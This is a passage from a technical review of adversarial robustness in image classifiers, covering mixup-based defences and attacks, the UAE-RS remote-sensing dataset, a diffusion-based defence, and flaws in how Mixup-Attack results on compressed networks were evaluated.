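where $F$ is the network's output, $F_{MI}$ is the defence's output and the gradient on the right is taken at the blend. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so the factor $\lambda$ has no effect on the step. If the gradients of the 15 blends are of similar size, the pixel in the example now gets the full 8 levels.

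After 50 steps, accuracy fell to 43.9%. The same network without Mixup Inference had 42.5%, so at most 1.4 points of the apparent 21-point gain remained. Tramèr and colleagues think more steps or repeated attacks would probably lower the accuracy further. The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 5.5 points and requires classifying each image many times.

### Combining mixup with adversarial training

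The network that Tramèr and colleagues attacked gets its robustness from training on adversarial perturbations. Such training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, and *Interpolated Adversarial Training* (2019) adds mixup to recover some of that accuracy. The method perturbs each image in a training pair separately, then blends the two images and their labels. It also trains on blends of the unperturbed images.

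Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification*, compare this order with two alternatives. One blends first and then perturbs the blend. The other, their own method, perturbs both parents but chooses the perturbations by their effect on the blend:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda(x_i + \delta_i) + (1-\lambda)(x_j + \delta_j).$$

PGD adjusts $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ to move the prediction as far as possible from the blended label. In the full method, it also adjusts $\lambda$. Bunk and colleagues left out the training on unperturbed blends to compare only the adversarial parts. They classify test images without blending, partly because of what happened to Mixup Inference. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for an 18-layer ResNet, using a faster version of AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

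| Training | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 83.3% | 49.8% | 47.3% |
| Blend, then perturb | 78.5% | 51.9% | 47.1% |
| Perturb, then blend | 82.5% | 49.7% | 46.6% |
| Adversarially Optimized Mixup | 79.8% | 54.0% | 48.7% |

Most of the benefit that mixing shows under PGD disappears under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. Blending before perturbing gains 2.1 points under PGD but loses 0.2 under AutoAttack. The full method gains 4.2 points under PGD but only 1.4 under AutoAttack, and its accuracy on unaltered images falls by 3.5 points. Perturbing before blending does slightly worse than adversarial training alone on every measure.

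With a larger network, the full method's lead under AutoAttack was only 0.7 points, 52.69% against 51.99%. Bunk and colleagues don't report how much their results vary between training runs, so a lead this small could be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class, the full method raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 24.9% to 29.1%. They didn't run AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, but judging by the CIFAR-10 results, it would probably have reduced the gain.

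Bunk and colleagues attribute their advantage to searching a larger space than earlier methods, but the space is larger only when the attacker can adjust $\lambda$. With a fixed $\lambda$, the blend's total perturbation is $\lambda\delta_i + (1-\lambda)\delta_j$, a weighted average of two changes that are each within the budget, so it is within the budget too. Setting $\delta_i = \delta_j$ produces every perturbation available to an attacker who perturbs the finished blend, so the two spaces are the same. Adjusting $\lambda$ didn't help on CIFAR-100, where accuracy under PGD was 29.1% with an adjustable $\lambda$ and 29.2% with a fixed one.

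Training on unperturbed blends, which Bunk and colleagues omitted, seems to matter more for accuracy on clean images. Pang and colleagues included it, and their network had 89.7% accuracy without an attack and 42.5% under 200-step PGD. Bunk and colleagues' version had 82.5% accuracy without an attack and 49.7% under 100-step PGD. The networks and training schedules differ, but this looks like the familiar trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

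### Mixing attacks on mixup-trained networks

The miss test in the original mixup paper used blended images, so it isn't evidence about attacks such as Admix. The Manifold Mixup and Mixup Inference papers are older than Admix, and Bunk and colleagues tested only with PGD and AutoAttack, so none of these three papers shows how mixup training affects resistance to Admix.

The closest experiment is Tramèr and colleagues' attack on Mixup Inference. Like Admix, it averages gradients over blends with images from other classes. But it blends images because the defence does, so its success doesn't show that blending would help an attack on a network that classifies images directly.

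A white-box attacker has little to gain from mixing, since plain PGD already reduces a mixup-trained CIFAR-10 network to about 3% accuracy. A transfer test would be more informative. It could compare Admix with an attack that averages the same number of gradients without mixing in other images, using pairs of networks that differ only in whether they were trained with mixup. Using each network as the surrogate in some tests and the victim in others would show whether mixup training makes a network's gradients more useful to Admix, and whether it makes the network harder for Admix to fool.

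## Reading robustness results obtained with the Mixup attack

Mixup-Attack makes an image's early features resemble those of a ten-image mixture. Researchers have also used it to test networks and defences unrelated to mixup. Some used images that Xu and Ghamisi had already attacked, and others ran the attack themselves. Readers can easily mistake both kinds of result for robust accuracy. In one paper, the accuracy reported under Mixup-Attack is more than twice the accuracy under a simpler attack.

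### UAE-RS, a fixed set of attacked images

Xu and Ghamisi released UAE-RS, a collection of attacked images, so that others could test a network without running the attack. According to IARAI, the classification part contains 1,050 images from UCM and 5,000 from AID, the two collections of aerial photographs. Mixcut-Attack, the variant that stacks strips, produced all of them, with ResNet18 as the surrogate. The segmentation part uses Mixup-Attack itself, with FCN-8s as the surrogate, but has only ten images. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of some of the 16 classifiers that IARAI lists.

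| Network | UCM, original | UCM, attacked | AID, original | AID, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (surrogate) | 95.9 | 3.0 | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50 | 96.8 | 25.5 | 92.7 | 6.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 97.0 | 17.1 | 95.5 | 10.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 96.3 | 24.9 | 93.0 | 23.5 |
| RegNetX-8GF | 97.1 | 40.8 | 96.2 | 19.2 |

Every classifier on the list loses at least 56 points on UCM. Of the nine networks that also appear in the paper, eight match it exactly on UCM. The exception is Inception-v3, where the list's 24.9% implies a success rate of 75.1%, but the paper gives 64.3% for the same attack, surrogate and victim. One of the two figures is probably a mistake.

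These accuracies are loose upper bounds even for ordinary networks, because the perturbations were designed for ResNet18. RegNetX-400MF's accuracy was 27.3% on the attacked UCM images, but 0.3% when Xu and Ghamisi ran I-FGSM directly on RegNetX-400MF with the same budget.

A fixed set of attacked images is much less informative about a defence built after the set's release. An attacker normally chooses the perturbation with the defence already in place, but these perturbations were chosen before the defence existed and can't be adapted to it. A defence that only stored the 1,050 attacked UCM images with their correct labels would score 100% on the set and resist no other attack. Real defences don't do this, but their designers may still choose the settings that work best on these particular perturbations.

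Xu and Ghamisi split each collection into training and test halves at random. Training a classifier on a new random half also creates a problem, because that half will probably include the originals of about half the attacked images.

### A diffusion-based defence

Yu, Ghamisi and Xu (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models*, tested a defence called UAD-RS on Mixcut and Mixup examples. It works like DiffPure, by adding noise to each input and then removing it with a diffusion model trained on unattacked images. The noisy version of an attacked image $x^{adv}$ is

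$$x_T = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\; x^{adv} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\;\xi ,$$

where $\xi$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_T$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps $T$ grows. If pixels run from −1 to 1 and $\bar\alpha_T$ is 0.9, the image keeps 95% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 levels out of 255. A perturbation of 8 levels is then hard to tell from the noise, and the diffusion model removes much of it along with the noise. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the picture.

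To choose $T$, Yu and colleagues clean 100 attacked images at each of 12 noise levels and look for the level at which the classifier's features for the cleaned images are closest to its features for unattacked training images. The diffusion model needs no information about the attack, but the choice of noise level uses a sample of images from the attack UAD-RS will face, so their claim that UAD-RS needs no such information is only partly true.

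The table shows accuracy on AID, in per cent, without and with the defence.

| Network | No attack | I-FGSM | Mixcut-Attack | Mixup-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91.2 | 0.0 → 57.1 | 28.4 → 48.0 | 3.6 → 30.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.8 | 0.0 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 31.5 | 0.0 → 32.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 96.4 | 0.0 → 56.4 | 2.6 → 34.8 | 0.1 → 34.5 |
| RegNetX-400MF | 94.3 | 0.0 → 67.7 | 23.7 → 59.4 | 24.8 → 53.3 |

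The defence recovers much less accuracy under the two mixing attacks than under I-FGSM, although I-FGSM is at least as damaging to the undefended networks. Averaged over the four networks, defended accuracy is 60% under I-FGSM, 43% under Mixcut-Attack and 38% under Mixup-Attack. Perhaps the diffusion model removes less of a perturbation that imitates other photographs because it is closer to real image content. On satellite images of Zurich, the defence made segmentation slightly worse in two of the eight combinations of network and mixing attack. For example, PSPNet's accuracy under Mixup-Attack fell from 54.9% to 53.1%.

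None of these tests was adaptive. Yu and colleagues computed the white-box attacks on the undefended classifiers and then passed the attacked images through UAD-RS. An adaptive attacker would include the noise and the denoising in every gradient calculation and average over several draws of the noise. An attack of this kind removed nearly all of Mixup Inference's apparent benefit, and DiffPure fails on most images under a strong transfer attack. A better attack would probably lower the defended accuracies in the table too.

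It's also unclear which attacked images Yu and colleagues used. They say the Mixcut and Mixup examples come directly from UAE-RS, but UAE-RS has no Mixup examples for classification. Their undefended DenseNet-121 classified 0.02% of the Mixcut images from AID correctly, while IARAI lists 10.2% for the same architecture. Xu and Ghamisi got the same 0.02% when they used DenseNet-121 as both surrogate and victim. Yu and colleagues also used the UAE-RS code, so they may have computed new images on each classifier.

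The UCM accuracies for the undefended RegNetX-400MF must be wrong. They are identical to the AID accuracies under all seven attacks, and one of them is 0.02%, which would mean that about a fifth of one image was classified correctly in a test set of 1,050.

### Compressed networks that seem to resist the attack

At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025, Schotthöfer and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory presented a method for compressing neural networks. They want networks that are small enough for drones and remote sensors but no easier to attack than full-sized ones.

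A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. If $W$ is $n \times n$, the method replaces it with a product $USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are $n \times r$, $S$ is $r \times r$, and $r$ is much smaller than $n$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $r = 50$, the layer needs 102,500 numbers instead of a million.

Schotthöfer and colleagues try to preserve robustness by controlling each layer's condition number $\kappa$. This is the largest singular value of the matrix divided by its smallest nonzero one, so it compares how much the matrix stretches different directions. For a network $f$, an input $X$ and a change $\delta$, they use the bound

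$$\frac{\|f(X+\delta)-f(X)\|}{\|f(X)\|}\cdot\frac{\|X\|}{\|\delta\|} \;\le\; \prod_\ell \kappa(W^\ell)\,\prod_\ell \kappa(\sigma^\ell),$$

where $\ell$ numbers the layers and $\sigma^\ell$ is a layer's activation function. The left side is the relative change in the output divided by the relative change in the input. The columns of $U$ and of $V$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so $\kappa(W) = \kappa(S)$, and it is enough to control the small matrix. Training therefore adds the penalty

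$$R(S) = \|S^\top S - \alpha^2 I\|, \qquad \alpha^2 = \|S\|^2/r ,$$

which is zero when all singular values are equal. If $S$ has the singular values 2 and 1, their squares are 4 and 1, $\alpha^2$ is 2.5, and the penalty is $\sqrt{1.5^2+1.5^2}$, or about 2.1.

The bound is loose for deep networks. Sixteen layers, each with a condition number of 2, would allow relative changes to grow by a factor of 65,536, even before counting the activation functions. A low bound wouldn't guarantee robustness either, because a small relative change in the output can still change the predicted class if the two highest scores are close. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the penalty helps.

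Schotthöfer and colleagues tested the networks with a one-step gradient attack, Jitter and Mixup-Attack. The table gives results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten training runs. Both compressed versions have about 94% fewer parameters than the uncompressed one. "Regularised" means trained with the penalty.

| Attack and budget | Uncompressed | Compressed | Compressed and regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
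| No attack | 89.8% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| One step, ε = 0.1 | 63.8% | 59.6% | 62.1% |
| One step, ε = 0.3 | 35.0% | 28.7% | 32.8% |
| Jitter, ε = 0.045 | 73.5% | 66.2% | 69.9% |
| Mixup, ε = 0.025 | 71.5% | 79.6% | 87.6% |
| Mixup, ε = 0.1 | 37.4% | 59.9% | 84.8% |
| Mixup, ε = 0.75 | 16.1% | 39.0% | 81.3% |

The regularised network scores 47 points higher than the uncompressed one under Mixup-Attack with ε = 0.1, but slightly lower under the other two attacks.

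The network's robust accuracy at ε = 0.75 must be far below the 81.3% measured under Mixup-Attack. The one-step attack and Mixup-Attack both limit each pixel change to between −ε and ε, so every perturbation allowed at 0.3 is also allowed at 0.75. The one-step attack reduces accuracy to 32.8% at 0.3, so robust accuracy at 0.75 is at most 32.8%. For at least 48 of every 100 test images, some allowed perturbation causes an error but Mixup-Attack doesn't find it. The standard deviations across training runs are about two percentage points, too small to explain the gap.

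Further results in the same paper suggest that the true figure is much lower. A second experiment used PGD, a standard iterative attack, on a regularised network with a penalty weight of 0.15 instead of 0.05. At ε = 0.3, PGD reduced this network's accuracy to 16.6%, compared with 29.9% for an uncompressed network. This reverses the ranking found under Mixup-Attack.

A version of the one-step attack that uses only the signs of the gradient lowered the accuracy of a network with the stronger penalty from 89.4% to 54.2% at ε = 0.006. If the inputs are standardised in the usual way, this ε allows a change of at most about 1.5 levels out of 255. In the same units, the Mixup budget of 0.75 is about 43 levels.

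The failure isn't limited to one network, but it doesn't happen everywhere. The table compares the two attacks at ε = 0.1.

| Network and data | Uncompressed: one step | Uncompressed: Mixup | Regularised: one step | Regularised: Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 63.8% | 37.4% | 62.1% | 84.8% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 64.2% | 40.9% | 63.8% | 78.4% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 63.7% | 16.0% | 69.3% | 27.8% |
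| VGG16, UCM | 76.4% | 37.3% | 78.7% | 70.1% |
| VGG11, UCM | 78.7% | 40.3% | 73.0% | 61.0% |
| ViT, UCM | 92.2% | 51.1% | 85.7% | 46.4% |

Mixup-Attack finds many more errors than the one-step attack on every uncompressed network. It finds fewer only on the regularised VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. The regularised vision transformer (ViT) trained on UCM does worse than the uncompressed one under both attacks.

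The uncompressed ViT on UCM shows the opposite problem. It has 89.7% accuracy under the one-step attack at ε = 0.3, but only 51.1% under Mixup-Attack at ε = 0.1. Using only the one-step attack would therefore overestimate the network's robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 by at least 38 points.

Part of Mixup-Attack's strength on the uncompressed networks comes from its step size rather than from mixing. Both attacks divide the gradient by its largest entry, but the one-step attack then multiplies it by ε, while Mixup-Attack uses a step size of 1 and clamps the result to ±ε. If ε is 0.1 and the scaled gradient at three pixels is 1, 0.25 and −0.05, the one-step attack changes the pixels by 0.1, 0.025 and −0.005, while one step of Mixup-Attack changes them by 0.1, 0.1 and −0.05. Mixup-Attack therefore makes a much larger total change within the same limit, which makes its failure on the regularised VGG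 networks harder to explain.

### Why the attack might miss the errors

Schotthöfer and colleagues suggest that scale invariance explains the result. Their version of Mixup-Attack averages gradients over dimmed copies of the image, as SIM does. A low condition number limits how strongly the output reacts to relative changes in the input, so they suspect that regularised networks resist this part of the attack. They left the hypothesis for future work.

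The results for the plain compressed network don't fit this explanation well. In the VGG16 layer that Schotthöfer and colleagues examined, compression without the penalty raised the condition number from 1.97 to 3.38. If low condition numbers protected against Mixup-Attack, this network should be the most vulnerable of the three. But on CIFAR-10 it does better than the uncompressed network at every budget, by 22 points at ε = 0.1. The condition numbers aren't decisive, because they come from a single layer of a network trained on UCM.

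The attack uses the dimmed copies only to calculate gradients, and the network's final test is on an image at full brightness, so resistance to dimming wouldn't protect that image directly. It could make the attack fail if the gradients from the dimmed copies pointed in the wrong direction for the full-brightness image, but that would be a form of gradient masking. Running the attack without the dimmed copies would test whether this happens.

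The feature term is another possible cause, because it rewards resemblance to the mixture rather than misclassification. Suppose a network chooses the correct class when feature $a_1$ exceeds feature $a_2$. The attacked image has the values 3 and 1, and the low-contrast mixture has 1.5 and 0.5. Matching the mixture exactly changes the features by 1.5 and 0.5, but $a_1$ is still larger, so the class stays the same. Lowering $a_1$ by 1.1 and raising $a_2$ by 1.1 would cause an error. The cross-entropy term should steer the attack towards such errors, but it has a weight of only 0.001. If compression changes the size of the early features, it could also change which term dominates. Repeating the attack with larger weights on the cross-entropy term would show whether this matters.

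### Differing definitions of the attack

The attack that Schotthöfer and colleagues define in their appendix isn't the one that Xu and Ghamisi published.

| | Xu and Ghamisi | Schotthöfer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient used for the step | Feature term and cross-entropy | Cross-entropy only |
| Weight of the cross-entropy | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Momentum | Yes | No |
| Dimmed copies | "Scale augmentation", with no formula | Five, with factors from 1/2 to 1/32 |
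| Random blend with the unperturbed image | No | Yes |
| Layer that supplies the features | First pooling layer | Not stated |
| Budget ε | 1 | 0.025 to 0.75 |

Both use five steps and a step size of 1.

The first row probably reflects a mistake. The appendix defines a loss with the feature term and the dimmed copies, but the next formula computes the step from the ordinary cross-entropy of the undimmed image. If that formula is taken literally, the feature term and the dimming have no effect, and the attack is an iterated version of the one-step attack with a larger step. Such an attack should be very unlikely to leave 81.3% accuracy at ε = 0.75 when a single smaller step leaves 32.8% at ε = 0.3.

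If the code uses the dimming factors in the appendix, it never calculates the cross-entropy on the full-brightness image that the network will be tested on. The appendix's factors start at one half, whereas SIM includes the image at full brightness. Two of the five factors are also below the range that Lin and colleagues tested for SIM. If the inputs are standardised, multiplying them by a small factor fades the picture to the average colour instead of to black.

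The random blend has the largest effect on paper. After computing a change $\delta$, the attack sets

$$x' = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)(x+\delta) = x + (1-\lambda)\,\delta, \qquad \lambda \sim \mathrm{Beta}(0.001,\, 0.001).$$

With a parameter this small, nearly every draw of $\lambda$ is almost exactly 0 or 1, and only about one in 200 falls between 0.01 and 0.99. The attack takes the full step when $\lambda$ is near 0 and stays where it is when $\lambda$ is near 1. As written, it therefore skips about half of its five steps, and one time in 32 it skips them all.

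The formula could also mean that $x$ is always the original image, in which case a $\lambda$ near 1 would undo all the earlier steps. Under this reading, about half of the attacked images would be almost unchanged, so accuracy could hardly fall below half of its original value, or 45% for the uncompressed VGG16 on CIFAR-10. That model's accuracy fell to 16.1%, which rules out this reading.

Skipped steps weaken the attack, but they affect all networks alike, so they can't by themselves explain why one network drops to 16.1% and another stays at 81.3%. They could still contribute to the gap if the attack needs several steps to find an error on the regularised network.

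Schotthöfer and colleagues say they used the UAE-RS code, so either their appendix describes a step that never ran or the code contains a random blend missing from Xu and Ghamisi's paper. The code that produced the results defines the attack, even where it differs from the formulas in either paper. Anyone who repeats the experiment should start from that code, record its version and check whether it draws a random $\lambda$. Until someone checks this, "Mixup" accuracies from the two papers aren't comparable, even on the same photographs.

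### Checks for a failing attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Carlini and colleagues, recommends several tests that would have exposed the problem. Two of them need only the figures that Schotthöfer and colleagues published.

One way to check whether the attack has failed is to raise its budget, ε. Raising ε thirtyfold, from 0.025 to 0.75, lowers the regularised VGG16's accuracy under Mixup-Attack by only 6 points, while the uncompressed network loses 55. In standardised units, an ε of about 2.2 is enough to turn any picture into uniform grey. At that budget, no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, so a higher reported accuracy would prove that the attack had failed.

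The same warning sign, a flat accuracy curve, appears under PGD for CondLR, an earlier compression method whose results Schotthöfer and colleagues list for comparison. One CondLR network's accuracy falls only from 56.9% to 54.6% as ε rises from 0.2 to 0.3, while the uncompressed network's falls from 40.8% to 29.9%. So a flat curve can be a sign of a weak test whichever attack produced it.

Mixup-Attack can also be compared with a one-step attack. It takes five steps, yet it does worse than the one-step attack on both regularised VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. An iterated version of the one-step attack would make the comparison cleaner, because it would differ from the original only in the number of steps. If the iterated version succeeded where Mixup-Attack failed, the cause of the failure would have to be Mixup-Attack's feature term, dimming or random blend.

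The number of steps needs a separate test. Five steps is a small number, especially if the attack skips half of them. An evaluator can keep doubling the number until accuracy stops falling, and restart the attack from several random points. It also helps to plot the attack's own loss and the cross-entropy against the number of steps. If the attack's loss keeps rising while the cross-entropy doesn't, the attack is succeeding at imitation without causing errors.

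Evaluators should then combine the attacks image by image. For the regularised VGG16 at ε = 0.1, accuracy is 62.1% under the one-step attack and 84.8% under Mixup-Attack. If images that the network misclassifies without an attack stay misclassified under both, the combined accuracy lies between 57.4% and 62.1%. It is 62.1% if Mixup-Attack fools the network only on images where the one-step attack also does, and 57.4% if the two attacks fool it on entirely different images.

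The uncompressed network's combined accuracy is at most 37.4%. The results do not show that the regularised network is 20 or more points more robust, because Mixup-Attack gives a fairly tight bound for one network and a useless one for the other. Running PGD, AutoAttack and a gradient-free attack on both networks would make the comparison fairer.

Finally, a result is hard to check without the exact settings. For Mixup-Attack, these include the units of ε, how the inputs were standardised, the step size, the number of steps, the layer that supplies the features and the weight of the cross-entropy loss. Choosing the layer needs particular care with vision transformers, because the standard ViT has no early pooling layer like the one Xu and Ghamisi used. Publishing the attacked images with the code would let others confirm that each perturbation stays within the budget and test the same images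 on the same network.
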